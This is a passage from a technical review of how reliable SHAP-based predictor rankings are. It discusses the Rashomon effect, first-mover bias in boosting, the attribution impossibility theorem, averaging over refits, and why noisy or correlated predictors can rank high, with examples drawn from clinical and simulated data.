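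The hospital data provided a better test, because the team could check what the SHAP values pointed to. They trained a model on the first year of procedures and applied it to the next three years, using SHAP values to divide the model's error among the predictors. They deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 partway through the later data. The swap was visible in the plot for room 6 but not in the overall error. Another plot showed a sudden rise in the error from the general anaesthesia column, which the team traced to a temporary, previously unnoticed fault in the hospital's electronic records.

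### A regression redesigned with SHAP values

SHAP values can also help a researcher improve a regression without replacing it. Yan and Tsaftaris (2026) took this approach in *Explainable AI to Guide the Design of Interpretable Prediction Models From High-Dimensional Data*, using the health records of 220,341 people aged 50 or over in Lothian, Scotland, of whom 8,489 had a fall or a related injury within a year. They fitted a random survival forest to 59 candidate predictors and used its SHAP values to redesign a Cox regression.

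An earlier preprint by Yan and colleagues, based on a similar cohort from the same region, describes the rules for the redesign:

- Drop a predictor if its mean absolute SHAP value is negligible.
- Add a curve if a predictor's SHAP values have almost no correlation with its own values.
- Add an interaction if a predictor's SHAP values differ between groups defined by another predictor, such as people under and over 65.

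The second rule detects U-shapes but can miss a curve that always rises, such as a risk that climbs steeply and then levels off.

In the published study, the redesigned Cox model dropped 15 predictors, added curves for four predictors (BMI, frailty, age and the deprivation of the person's area), and let the effects of frailty, osteoporosis, stroke and loop diuretics vary with age. Its C-index was 0.719, compared with 0.715 for the original model (95% confidence interval for the difference 0.001 to 0.007). The C-index is the share of comparable pairs of people in which the one who falls first has the higher predicted risk, so the redesigned model ranked about four more pairs per thousand correctly. Calibration, the agreement between predicted and actual risks, barely changed.

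Such a small gain suggests that a plain regression had already captured most of the information in these predictors about who will fall. Curves and interactions may exist without much changing how people rank by risk. The gains were also small in the preprint, where the forest, which was free to use any pattern, reached 0.820, compared with 0.805 for the plain Cox model and 0.815 for the redesigned one. The preprint's redesign added 221 interactions, while the published one added four. The cohort and the outcome had changed in between, but the difference is still a reason not to treat each recommended interaction as a discovery.

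The benefit was larger when Yan and Tsaftaris started with all 409 available predictors. The redesign removed 304 of them, cut the number of parameters from 423 to 129 and raised the C-index from 0.713 to 0.722. The calibration slope, which is below 1 when predictions are too extreme, improved from 0.846 to 0.952. The redesign mostly removed predictors, which a lasso can also do, so the result does not show that SHAP values were necessary.

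The study used a random forest, which grows its trees independently on random samples of the data and averages them, so it is not evidence for boosted trees.

### Boosted trees and regression in small samples

Flexible models need more data, and many clinical studies have only a few hundred patients. Kalaycıoğlu, Pavlou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the sample size requirements of tree-based ensemble machine learning techniques*, measured the cost in simulations. They started from the records of 217,216 patients admitted to hospital with acute coronary syndrome, with ten predictors and a death rate of about 6%. They then simulated new outcomes from several known models and measured how far each method's predicted risks were from the true ones. The errors below are in percentage points:

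| Source of the simulated outcomes | Patients | Logistic regression | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1,182 | 1.56 | 2.81 |
| Logistic regression | 15,105 | 0.41 | 1.76 |
| Boosted trees | 1,182 | 2.38 | 2.37 |
| Boosted trees | 15,105 | 1.79 | 1.01 |
| Regression with all pairwise interactions | 1,182 | 2.83 | 3.06 |
| Regression with all pairwise interactions | 15,105 | 2.35 | 2.15 |

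Boosted trees had no real advantage with 1,182 patients, of whom about 74 would die, even when a boosted model had generated the outcomes. They needed at least two to three times the sample size recommended for logistic regression to reach the same target accuracy. In a second dataset, on heart failure, several predictors had curved effects. Logistic regression with splines (flexible curves for single predictors) did best overall in that dataset, and boosted trees came second.

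It is hard to choose between boosted trees and logistic regression from small clinical studies. *Predictors of Six-Month Functional Outcome After Chronic Subdural Hematoma Surgery*, a study of 78 patients, reports an AUC (the C-index for a yes-or-no outcome) of 0.885 for XGBoost and 0.881 for logistic regression. This difference of 0.004 is well below the roughly 0.031 that the study calculated it could reliably detect. In *Construction and clinical validation of a machine learning-based risk prediction model*, a study of wound healing with 55 poor outcomes, boosting scored 0.925 on the training data and logistic regression 0.864, but logistic regression was the most stable in validation. A SHAP ranking from the boosted model would partly describe patterns that did not hold up in new patients.

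### Tabular foundation models

For many years, boosted trees were the usual choice for the most accurate predictions from tables of data. They now compete with tabular foundation models, the best known of which is TabPFN, from Prior Labs. TabPFN is a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, and was trained on millions of synthetic tables. It takes a researcher's training rows as input and predicts the outcomes of new rows in one pass, without fitting any parameters to the training rows.

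*TabArena (2025)*, a benchmark with 51 small and medium-sized datasets, found that foundation models for small data performed as well as boosted trees or better. In May 2026, Prior Labs reported in *TabPFN-3 (2026)* that its new model beat tuned versions of XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost in at least 80% of comparisons on this benchmark. The company's September report, *TabPFN-3.5 (2026)*, describes foundation models as the strongest predictors on standard benchmarks.

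*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction (2026)* found a similar pattern in loan-default data. TabPFN-3 beat CatBoost on 13 of 14 datasets, by an average of 0.015 AUC. The gain tended to shrink as datasets grew, and the one dataset where TabPFN-3 did not beat CatBoost had 307,511 rows.

Results on clinical data are more mixed. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues, 2026) compared TabPFN 2.5, an older version, with 12 established models on 12 tasks. TabPFN beat the best established model on two tasks and lost to it on ten, mostly by less than 0.02 in AUC. Picking the best of 12 models after seeing the scores gives the established models an advantage. Still, the best one was a boosted model on 11 of the 12 tasks.

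The newer TabPFN-3 did not consistently outperform XGBoost in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow (2026)*. It scored 0.842 on a small diabetes dataset and 0.901 on a small heart dataset, against 0.828 and 0.885 for XGBoost, but both differences are within the reported margins of error. XGBoost was clearly ahead on two large intensive-care databases, scoring 0.819 to TabPFN-3's 0.792 on MIMIC and 0.792 to 0.759 on eICU.

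*Systematic evaluation of machine learning models for clinical risk prediction* (Wu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on eight datasets from a single Chinese hospital. TabPFN and CatBoost were the most consistent. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.831 and CatBoost 0.883, but on another, logistic regression was 0.001 behind. No general rule about regression and boosted trees would have predicted both results, so a study that reports a SHAP ranking should also report how well a regression predicts the same outcome.

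Foundation models also need an adequate sample. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (Ebrahim, 2026) compared three foundation models with five established methods, including LightGBM, on simulated patients whose true risks were known. When 3% or 10% of patients had the event, no method produced well-calibrated risks in at least 80% of samples, even with 3,000 patients. Any error in a patient's predicted risk is also divided among that patient's SHAP values.

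Boosted trees have a practical advantage over transformers for ranking predictors because TreeSHAP can compute exact SHAP values for them. TreeSHAP does not work on transformers, so researchers usually have to estimate the values instead. If the ranking is the main result, a gain of 0.01 in AUC from using a transformer may not be worth the additional uncertainty.

### Models whose effects can be read directly

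An additive model makes it unnecessary to explain a complex model afterwards. It predicts with a sum of separate effects, each of which the researcher can plot in full. The explainable boosting machine, developed at Microsoft Research, learns these effects with boosted trees. Each tree uses only one predictor, and the algorithm adds up all the trees for that predictor to form a single curve. It can then add effects for selected pairs. *Exploring Factors Affecting Student Learning Satisfaction during COVID-19 in South Korea (2024)*, which applies the method to survey data, gives the general form. With the constant written out, it is

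$$g\bigl(\mathbb{E}[y]\bigr)=\beta_0+\sum_i f_i(x_i)+\sum_{i<j}f_{ij}(x_i,x_j),$$

where $g$ puts the prediction on a suitable scale, such as log-odds for a yes-or-no outcome. Other additive models, such as those reviewed in *FlagGAM (2026)*, learn the curves with neural networks.

The original cough-and-fever scores fit this form exactly. Each score starts at 25. A cough adds 25 points and no cough subtracts 25, while a fever adds 20 and no fever subtracts 20. Having both symptoms or neither adds another 20, and having only one subtracts 20. Readers can compute all four scores from these rules, but not from a bar chart of 25 for cough and 20 for fever.

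If the model has no pair effects, the marginal SHAP value of a predictor is simply its curve minus the curve's average:

$$\phi_i=f_i(x_i)-\mathbb{E}\bigl[f_i(X_i)\bigr].$$

A SHAP dependence plot then shows the curve itself, moved up or down.

Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for such models in her 2019 paper *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*. She argues that no explanation can be completely faithful to a complex model, because an explanation that was would be the model itself. People who rely on the explanation may therefore misunderstand how the model reaches a decision. She also argues that readable models don't have to be less accurate, and that for tables of meaningful predictors the difference in accuracy is often negligible.

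Her first argument needs some adjustment for TreeSHAP, which computes SHAP values exactly once the researcher has chosen a rule for handling absent predictors. But a SHAP bar chart is still a summary, and different models can produce the same chart, as the additive and interacting versions of the cough-and-fever model do.

Whether her second argument holds depends on the data. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability (2025)* describes explainable boosting machines as comparable in accuracy to XGBoost and random forests, and the small gains in the falls study suggest that a readable model would be nearly as accurate there. An additive model will do worse when the outcome depends on combinations of three or more predictors. Readable models can also be poorly calibrated when samples are small. With 200 patients, a spline-based additive model had the largest calibration error of all the methods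 in Ebrahim's simulation, between 4.3 and 5.3 percentage points, compared with 1.8 to 4.0 for a penalised logistic regression.

Defenders of complex models also reply that a simple model can mislead, as the lasso did in the simulation with BMI. This is a good argument against models that fit straight lines, but not against explainable boosting machines, which can learn a U-shape. A stronger reply is that additive models become hard to read as they grow. With the 79 predictors in the mortality data, a reader would have to study 79 curves and up to 3,081 pair effects. Some researchers argue that accuracy should come before interpretability in clinical AI, a view that Yan and colleagues mention but do not share.

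A researcher can often avoid the dispute by fitting both kinds of model to the same training data. If the additive model predicts outcomes for held-out patients about as well, its curves are more informative than a SHAP ranking. If the boosted trees are clearly better, the researcher can use SHAP interaction values to find candidate pairs of predictors to add to the additive model, then compare the models again on new data to test whether those pairs account for the difference.

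## How boosting divides credit among correlated predictors

Held-out error can show which of two models predicts better, but models with nearly the same error can rank the same predictors in opposite orders. This happens easily when predictors are correlated. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are near-copies of one measurement, both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.99. The outcome is $x_1+x_2$ plus noise with a variance of 1. Three models then compare as follows, using marginal SHAP values:

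| Model | Mean squared error | Mean absolute SHAP, $x_1$ | Mean absolute SHAP, $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2x_1$ | 1.020 | 1.60 | 0 |
| $x_1+x_2$ | 1.000 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| $0.5x_1+1.5x_2$ | 1.005 | 0.40 | 1.20 |

The first model ranks $x_1$ highest, the second ranks $x_1$ and $x_2$ equally, and the third ranks $x_2$ highest. With 500 test patients, the difference in error between the first two models has a standard error of about 0.013, so it would often be unclear from the test data which is better.

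### The Rashomon set

The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same incident. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define the Rashomon set as all models whose expected loss is at most $\varepsilon$ above that of a reference model:

$$\mathcal R(\varepsilon)=\bigl\{f\in\mathcal F:\ \mathbb E[L(f)]\le\mathbb E[L(f_{\text{ref}})]+\varepsilon\bigr\}.$$

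Here $\mathcal F$ is the class of models under consideration and $L$ is the loss. In the example, the reference model is $x_1+x_2$, and a model $a\,x_1+(2-a)\,x_2$ has an extra squared error of $2(1-\rho)(a-1)^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the predictors. With $\varepsilon=0.02$ and $\rho=0.99$, $a$ can be anything from 0 to 2, so either predictor can get all the credit. With $\rho=0.5$, $a$ has to lie between 0.86 and 1.14, so the order can still change, but neither predictor can get much more credit than the other.

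*Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) lists several ways to summarise importance across a set of good models. Fisher and colleagues report the range of each predictor's importance. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) treats each model as a point whose coordinates are its reliance on each predictor, and *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) gives a distribution of each predictor's importance. Other researchers keep only the orderings that hold in all the good models.

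For small decision trees, a program can list thousands of near-optimal models. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compares the predictor ranking from the single best tree with the ranking from at least 10,000 good ones, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.71 on the diabetes dataset but −0.22 on the bank dataset. Using the best 100 trees instead of one raised tau to 0.89 on diabetes and 0.64 on bank. Nobody can list all the good boosted models for a typical dataset, so researchers sample some by retraining with a different seed, sample of rows or settings.

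### Dilution

Even when a model treats near-copies equally, its ranking can mislead. Suppose five questionnaire items measure one construct, every pair of items has a correlation of 0.9, and the outcome depends on their mean with a weight of 2.0. If the model divides this weight equally, each item gets a weight of 0.40. An unrelated predictor with a weight of 0.5 then has a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.40, compared with 0.32 for each item. All five items rank below this predictor, although together they move the predictions almost four times as far as it does.

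This is dilution, and it is strongest when the items are highly correlated, because their SHAP values then usually have the same sign within a row. At the other extreme, a model could put all the weight on one item and lose some accuracy. That item would rank first and the other four last. Boosted trees usually fall in between, so a construct's position in the chart depends partly on how unevenly the trees happened to use its items.

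### First-mover bias

The loop from residuals to trees can make the division less even. Take the population in which 40% of people have both cough and fever, 40% have neither, and 10% have each symptom alone. The scores are again 90 for both symptoms, 10 for cough alone and 0 otherwise. With one-split trees and a learning rate of 0.1, boosting goes as follows:

1. The residuals average 37 with a cough and −37 without it, against 35 and −35 for fever. The first tree splits on cough.
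2. This tree removes a tenth of cough's 37 points, or 3.7. Most people with a cough also have a fever, so it removes 2.2 of fever's 35 points as well.
3. Cough now has 33.3 points and fever 32.8, so the second tree also splits on cough.
4. That leaves 30.0 points for cough and 30.8 for fever, and the third tree splits on fever.

If the symptoms had been independent with the same starting averages, the first tree would have left fever's 35 points unchanged, and the second tree would have split on fever instead of splitting on cough again.

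Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, argue that a small early advantage for one of several correlated predictors builds up over hundreds of trees. In their account, a tiny difference determines which predictor is used for the first split. The first tree then removes part of the signal the predictors share, and the remaining residuals slightly favour the predictor already used. They call the resulting concentration of credit first-mover bias.

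Their simplest calculation uses an outcome equal to predictor $A$ plus noise, and a second predictor $B$ whose correlation with $A$ is $\rho$. Each step fits a regression on one predictor and adds it with learning rate $\eta$. After a first step on $A$, the possible gains are

$$\text{gain}(A)=(1-\eta)^2,\qquad \text{gain}(B)=\rho^2(1-\eta)^2.$$

At a correlation of 0.9, the gain from $A$ is 1.23 times the gain from $B$. The ratio stays the same at every later step, so the algorithm never chooses $B$, although $B$ alone could explain 81% of the variance that $A$ explains.

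The calculation shows how a predictor with a modest lead can end up with all of the credit, but $A$ already had that lead before the first step. If the outcome depends equally on $A$ and $B$, the first choice is arbitrary, and a step on $A$ reduces the gain from $A$ more than the gain from $B$. The next step therefore uses $B$, and the two predictors alternate. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that threshold splits, deeper trees and column subsampling break the alternation in real boosted models. They do not derive this, so the case for first-mover bias rests mainly on experiments.

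### One long sequence against many independent models

Caraker and colleagues simulated 5,000 rows with 50 predictors in ten groups of five. The outcome was a weighted sum of the group means plus noise, with weights from 2.0 down to 0. When the correlation within groups was 0.9, the share of a group's importance that went to its top member grew steadily with the number of trees in a single model. The share stayed flat when they spread the same total number of trees over independently trained models and averaged the results.

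They then compared whole workflows over 50 repetitions, each with newly simulated data. The usual workflow picks the best of 30 tuned models. The large model has about 15,000 trees in one sequence. Seed averaging trains 30 models with the same settings and different seeds, then averages their SHAP values. DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP), the team's own method, averages over models with deliberately different settings. Stability is the average rank correlation between the rankings from two repetitions:

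| Correlation within groups | Usual workflow | One large model | Seed averaging | DASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.972 | 0.955 | 0.975 | 0.973 |
| 0.5 | 0.974 | 0.967 | 0.979 | 0.977 |
| 0.9 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.978 | 0.977 |
| 0.95 | 0.952 | 0.927 | 0.980 | 0.977 |

All the values are high because most pairs of predictors come from groups with different weights, which makes them easy to order. The methods differ more clearly at the top of the ranking, where the five strongest predictors all belong to one group. At a correlation of 0.9, agreement on the top five was about 0.55 for the usual workflow, 0.43 for the large model, 0.86 for DASH and 0.92 for seed averaging.

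The results support averaging more clearly than they support the proposed mechanism. The large model was 0.017 less stable than the usual one when the predictors were uncorrelated and 0.020 less stable at a correlation of 0.9, so the gap barely grew. At that correlation it also predicted worse, with a root mean squared error of 0.733 against 0.613. Overfitting could therefore explain part of its instability, since a long sequence of trees can also fit chance differences between near-copies. The better evidence that correlation matters is that the usual workflow became less stable at high correlations, while the averaged models did not.

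Every method became less stable when the simulated outcome included curved effects and interactions. At a correlation of 0.9, the stability scores were 0.811 for the usual workflow, 0.857 for seed averaging and 0.887 for DASH. Independently trained models may learn different interactions in this setting, and averaging does not fully remove those differences.

The methods differed most in stability on the Breast Cancer Wisconsin data, which has 30 measurements of cell nuclei for each of 569 tumour samples. Twenty-one pairs of measurements have correlations above 0.9. The usual workflow had a stability of 0.376, compared with 0.862 for seed averaging and 0.925 for DASH. Picking the best of 200 models instead of 30 slightly lowered the usual workflow's stability, to 0.339. Each repetition used the same rows but reran the tuning, so these figures reflect changes in the winning settings as well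 as in the seed. On housing data with eight predictors and weaker correlations, the usual workflow scored 0.969, and DASH's 0.978 was not a significant improvement.

### The attribution impossibility theorem

The same team asked whether any ranking method could avoid the problem. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, define three properties of a ranking:

- It is faithful to a model if it puts one predictor above another whenever the first has the greater importance in that model.
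- It is stable if it stays the same for every model.
- It is complete if it puts every pair of predictors in order.

The theorem assumes that for any two predictors in a correlated group, one model gives the first more importance and another model gives the second more. Under this assumption, no ranking can have all three properties.

To prove this, suppose a ranking is faithful, stable and complete, and let $j$ and $k$ be two predictors in the same group. Because the ranking is complete, it puts one of them first, say $j$. Because it is stable, it puts $j$ above $k$ for every model. But some model gives $k$ more importance, and a ranking faithful to that model must put $k$ above $j$, which is a contradiction.

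The proof does not depend on trees or SHAP values, and the team also checked it in the proof assistant Lean. Its argument is that one ranking cannot match two models that put the same pair of predictors in opposite orders. How much this matters in practice depends on whether good models order a given pair differently. Caraker and colleagues show that they do when the two predictors are interchangeable in the population and a randomised training algorithm treats them alike, because each order then has a probability of one half. Conditional SHAP values do not avoid the problem if the predictors have equal causal effects.

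Two predictors can be highly correlated and still have a stable order. In data on 32,581 loans from LendingClub, the borrower's age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was consistently ranked higher, with about three times the importance. A researcher can therefore rank predictors separated by large gaps in importance and report the others as tied.

The paper also predicts how unequal the credit will be, and these predictions need much stronger assumptions. One is that a predictor's importance is proportional to the number of splits on it. Another is a formula for how many splits the first-chosen predictor gets. Together they imply that its importance exceeds that of a correlated neighbour by a factor of

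$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}.$$

At a correlation of 0.9, the factor is 5.3. In simulated data, the measured ratio of split counts was only 2.0 for one-split trees, 1.3 for trees of depth 3 and 1.9 for trees of depth 6. Importance per split also varied between predictors, with a standard deviation of 35% of the mean for one-split trees and 66% for trees of depth 6. Caraker and colleagues describe the bounds as order-of-magnitude predictions, and the impossibility theorem does not depend on them.

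### How often correlated pairs change places

Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets to see how common the problem is. They refitted an XGBoost model 20 times on each, with different seeds and with row and column subsampling. For every pair of predictors with a correlation above 0.5, they calculated the flip rate, the share of refits that ranked the two predictors in the less common order. In 52 datasets, or 68%, at least one such pair had a flip rate above 10%.

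A dataset with many predictors meets the criterion easily, because one unstable pair among thousands is enough, and that pair may rank near the bottom. The share of unstable datasets was 35% with fewer than 20 predictors and 93% with 20 or more. Caraker and colleagues consider 68% a lower bound, since 20 refits can miss an unstable pair. They may be right about the share of datasets with at least one unreliable pair, but the figure does not mean that the top predictor changes in 68% of datasets.

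In the breast cancer data, the largest perimeter and the largest area of the cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.98, and both rank high. Across 50 seeds, their flip rate was 48%, close to the 50% expected if their order were random. Average area and average concave points, which have a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, had a flip rate of 2%.

Each seed in this experiment also used a new split of the training and test data, so model randomness was not the only source of the flips. Fixing the split reduced the number of pairs with a flip rate above 10% from 162 to 102 out of 435. The choice of software made little difference. With varying splits, LightGBM had 183 such pairs and CatBoost had 160.

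### Are the true coefficients the right target?

A stable ranking could still be wrong, so simulations also compare rankings with a known truth. In *Explainability in machine learning*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Cickovic and Serafino used two synthetic datasets with 50,000 rows and 50 predictors each. The predictors were independent in one dataset and correlated in the other, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20. The outcome was a linear combination of the predictors plus noise.

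One study fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a boosted model and a neural network, applied SHAP and three other explanation methods to each, and repeated this 500 times. It measured the rank correlation between each method's ranking and the true coefficients for the top ten predictors. This rank correlation was close to 1 when the predictors were independent. When they were correlated, its median was typically between 0.3 and 0.8, depending on the model and the method, and some runs gave negative values. Predictors in the true top three often dropped far down the ranking.

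A single large error can sharply lower a rank correlation over ten predictors. If the third predictor drops to tenth place and the others keep their order, the correlation falls from 1 to 0.66. Caraker and colleagues also used the true coefficients as their standard, and when predictors were correlated at 0.9, the usual workflow's agreement with those coefficients was 0.978. But they ranked all 50 predictors, many of which had clearly different weights. Neither figure is a general estimate of how accurate SHAP rankings are.

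The true coefficients are the right target for a researcher who wants to know how the simulated outcome was produced. Each coefficient gives the change in the outcome when one predictor changes and the others stay fixed, and coefficients are comparable only if the predictors have the same spread. They are a poor target for a researcher who wants to know which measurements carry information about the outcome. Suppose the outcome depends only on $x_1$, and $x_2$ has a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$. The coefficient of $x_2$ is zero, yet $x_2$ alone can explain 81% of the variance that $x_1$ explains. A ranking by information should put $x_2$ near the top, but this would count as an error in the Bank simulation.

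The simulation therefore shows that people shouldn't read a SHAP ranking as a list of coefficients when predictors are even mildly correlated. It doesn't show how well the same rankings describe the fitted models.

### Averaging over refits

Averaging across refits is the most direct remedy for instability. If one refit favours perimeter and the next favours area, their average divides the credit more evenly. Averaging over seeds is simple to code, but it helps only if training subsamples rows or columns. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 XGBoost models with different seeds and no subsampling, and all 50 gave the same ranking.

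DASH adds several steps to make the models differ more:

1. Train 200 XGBoost models with random settings, each tree using only 10% to 50% of the predictors.
2. Keep the models whose validation score is close to the best.
3. Select up to 30 of these that rely on the predictors in different ways.
4. Compute marginal SHAP values for each selected model and average them row by row.
5. Calculate how much each predictor's SHAP values vary between models, relative to its importance.

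On the simulated data, one DASH ranking took 140 seconds and seed averaging took 234, compared with 44 for the usual workflow. DASH was faster than seed averaging because it computed SHAP values for about 12 models instead of 30. Replacing step 3 with a random selection from the models that passed step 2 lowered the stability score only from 0.977 to 0.976. Seed averaging is therefore a reasonable default, although DASH did better on the breast cancer data and in the simulation with curved effects.

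The number of refits needed depends on the pair. Let $\Delta$ be the average difference in importance between two predictors, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of that difference across refits. To put the pair in the wrong order at most 5% of the time, the average needs about

$$M=2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

independent refits. If the difference is half its standard deviation, 11 refits are enough. For tumour perimeter and area it is about 0.15 standard deviations, which requires 120. Caraker and colleagues report that this pair's flip rate fell from 45% for single models to 30% for averages of 25 and to zero for averages of 50. But they had only 50 models to draw from, so every average of 50 used the same models and could not differ. The mean absolute SHAP values were 0.940 and 0.901, a difference that few readers would care about even if the order were certain. A pairwise Z-test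 on the refits can show which differences are too small to report as an order.

Averaging also has drawbacks that more computing cannot remove. The result describes a collection of models, so it can't explain a decision made by one deployed model. Averaging can also give credit to a predictor that has no effect on the outcome. In a simulation by Caraker and colleagues, only one of two correlated predictors affected the outcome. At a correlation of 0.9, the inactive one received 6.8% of the credit under the usual workflow, 7.4% under seed averaging and 8.9% under DASH. At 0.95, it received 17.3% under DASH.

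Changing the seed also leaves the sample of patients unchanged. When the team varied the data and the model separately at a correlation of 0.9, the choice of model accounted for 41% of the variance in importance under the usual workflow, and the data for 38%. Under DASH, the model's share fell to 16%, and most of the remaining variance came from the data.

### Explaining one ensemble instead

*Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, 2026) appears to give the opposite advice, which is to average the predictions of several models first and then explain the combined model once. Its main argument concerns measures based on prediction error, such as leave-one-covariate-out and SAGE. Training a model on limited data adds error that distorts these measures. Averaging the importance scores of many such models doesn't remove the distortion, but averaging their predictions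 reduces it, because the squared error of an average prediction is never larger than the average of the squared errors.

For leave-one-covariate-out with squared error, they show that combining $B$ models multiplies the error in the importance score by about

$$r+\frac{1-r}{B},$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the models' outputs. Ten models with a correlation of 0.5 would reduce it to 55% of its size.

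Their largest example predicts BMI from blood proteins in 46,382 participants of the UK Biobank, a large health study. They kept 50 of 2,922 proteins and trained ten LightGBM models with different settings, each on its own random resample of the participants. The combined model explained 62% of the variance in BMI, compared with 54% for the average single model. IGFBP-1 and IGFBP-2, which have known links to insulin and body fat, were clearly important in the combined model. When the team instead averaged the single models' importance scores, the error bars for these proteins largely overlapped zero.

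The two kinds of advice largely agree for SHAP values. Shapley values add up across models, so averaging signed SHAP values row by row, as DASH does, gives exactly the SHAP values of the averaged prediction. This holds if all the models use the same background data and their predictions are on the same scale, such as log-odds.

Averaging SHAP values over refitted models gives a different result if the researcher takes absolute values first, as Caraker and colleagues do in *The Attribution Impossibility*. If a predictor's SHAP value for a patient is +1 in half the models and −1 in the other half, the signed average is 0 but the average of the absolute values is 1. The signed average describes what the combined model does with the predictor, while the average of the absolute values also counts disagreement between the models as importance.

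Some of the confusion comes from the word "ensemble", which can mean either the trees within a single boosted model or a set of separately trained models. Paillard and colleagues combine separately trained models, while Caraker and colleagues used the name "Ensemble SHAP" for a single boosted sequence of 2,000 trees. The stability of that sequence at a correlation of 0.9 was 0.956, no better than the usual workflow, so adding trees to one model does not replace training several.

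### Grouping and dropping duplicates

Grouping correlated predictors lets the researcher rank them as a unit, and it needs no extra refits. In the example with two near-copies, the three models divided credit between $x_1$ and $x_2$ in completely different ways. But if the researcher adds the two SHAP values within each row before taking absolute values, the pair gets a mean absolute value of 1.60 in the first model and 1.59 in the other two. Grouping also prevents dilution, because a construct with five items gets one bar instead of having its credit split across five.

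A drawback of grouping predictors is that someone has to choose the groups. Blood pressure may be correlated with both age and kidney function even if those two are only weakly related, so there is no obviously right way to divide the three. Cickovic and Serafino recommend explanations at the group level but warn that defining groups among many correlated variables can become a research task in itself. A group's bar also doesn't show which member to measure in future. Caraker and colleagues suggest reporting the group's total, listing its members and stating how often their order changed between refits.

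Dropping duplicates before training is simpler and makes the model smaller. It works best when the columns record the same thing, such as weight in kilograms and in pounds. With the near-copies at a correlation of 0.99, dropping $x_2$ and refitting raises the mean squared error from 1.00 to 1.02. At a correlation of 0.7, the error would rise to 1.51, because $x_2$ then contains much information that the other predictor lacks. The remaining predictor also gets credit that would have gone to the dropped one. If a study keeps only tumour perimeter, a high rank for perimeter is evidence about tumour size in general.

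Removing predictors one at a time can reveal such stand-ins. Salih's (2024) review, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Multicollinearity*, describes a procedure called Modified Index Position, which removes the top predictor, refits the model, ranks the remaining predictors and repeats. If area takes the top position after perimeter is removed, area probably carries much of the same information. The procedure needs about as many refits as there are predictors, and each refit can be unstable.

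Salih, Boscolo Galazzo and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing the Contribution of Dependent Features in XAI Methods*, tested a correction for dependent predictors on models that distinguished men from women using nine MRI heart measurements. They report that the corrected ranking was more robust than the original SHAP ranking. They had no known correct ranking to compare it with, and judged it by biological plausibility and by principal component analysis, which replaces correlated measurements with uncorrelated combinations.

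## Why irrelevant predictors can rank high

A predictor can also rank high when it is unrelated to the outcome and uncorrelated with anything that is related to it. Every finite sample contains chance patterns, and a predictor with many distinct values gives the training algorithm more possible splits, and so more chances to fit one of those patterns. TreeSHAP then correctly attributes part of the model's predictions to that predictor, because the model does use it.

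### How noise wins splits

In a small example, three of six patients have the outcome (coded 1), three do not (coded 0), and the two predictors are pure noise. One is a yes-or-no variable that divides the patients into two groups of three, so a tree can split on it in only one way. The other is a laboratory value that differs for every patient and puts them in random order, which allows five possible splits.

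The squared error before any split is 1.5. Counting the 20 equally likely arrangements of the outcomes gives these chances for the gain of each predictor's best split:

| Gain of the best split | Yes-or-no variable | Laboratory value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 90% | – |
| 0.30 | – | 40% |
| 0.75 | – | 50% |
| 1.50 | 10% | 10% |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.65 |

If both predictors are candidates for the same split, the laboratory value scores higher 90% of the time, the other predictor scores higher 9% of the time, and they tie in the remaining 1%.

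Suppose that sorting the patients from lowest to highest laboratory value happens to put their outcomes in the order 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0. A split after the second patient predicts 1 for the first two patients and 0.25 for the other four. The average prediction is 0.5, so the SHAP values of the laboratory value are +0.5 for two patients and −0.25 for four, and their mean absolute value is 0.33. The yes-or-no variable isn't used in the split, so its SHAP values are all zero. These SHAP values accurately describe the tree, even though it has learned nothing about the illness.

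More patients make irrelevant predictors less likely to rank high, because the gain from a real effect grows with the number of rows while the gain from noise hardly changes. But each split is chosen using only the rows that reach it, so irrelevant predictors are most easily picked at deep splits with few rows.

Zhang, Zhang and Li (2023), in *Unbiased Gradient Boosting Decision Tree with Unbiased Feature Importance*, prove that without penalties a split's gain on the training rows is never negative, so a useless split never appears to do harm. In their example, a yes-or-no predictor raises the outcome by 0.1, the noise has a variance of 1, and two other predictors, one with six categories and one continuous, are irrelevant. Both irrelevant predictors had a higher gain than the real one in the boosted model. If the real predictor is "yes" in half the rows, it takes 400 rows for its true effect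 to remove as much squared error as a single random split removes on average.

A categorical predictor can offer even more ways to split the data than a numeric one. Some programs sort the categories by their average outcome before looking for a threshold, which lets them find the best of all possible two-way groupings. Ten categories can be divided into two groups in 511 ways, and twenty in more than half a million.

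*Prediction of Tinnitus Perception Based on Daily Life MHealth Data*, a study using boosted trees, says age ranked high in its results partly because a tree can split on age many times but on a yes-or-no predictor only once. Age may also matter for tinnitus, and the number of possible splits does not show how much of its rank is noise.

### The passenger numbers of the Titanic

Loecher (2020), in *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees*, fitted a random forest to predict Titanic passengers' survival from their age, sex, ticket class and passenger number. Passenger number received SHAP importance, although it should have no bearing on survival.

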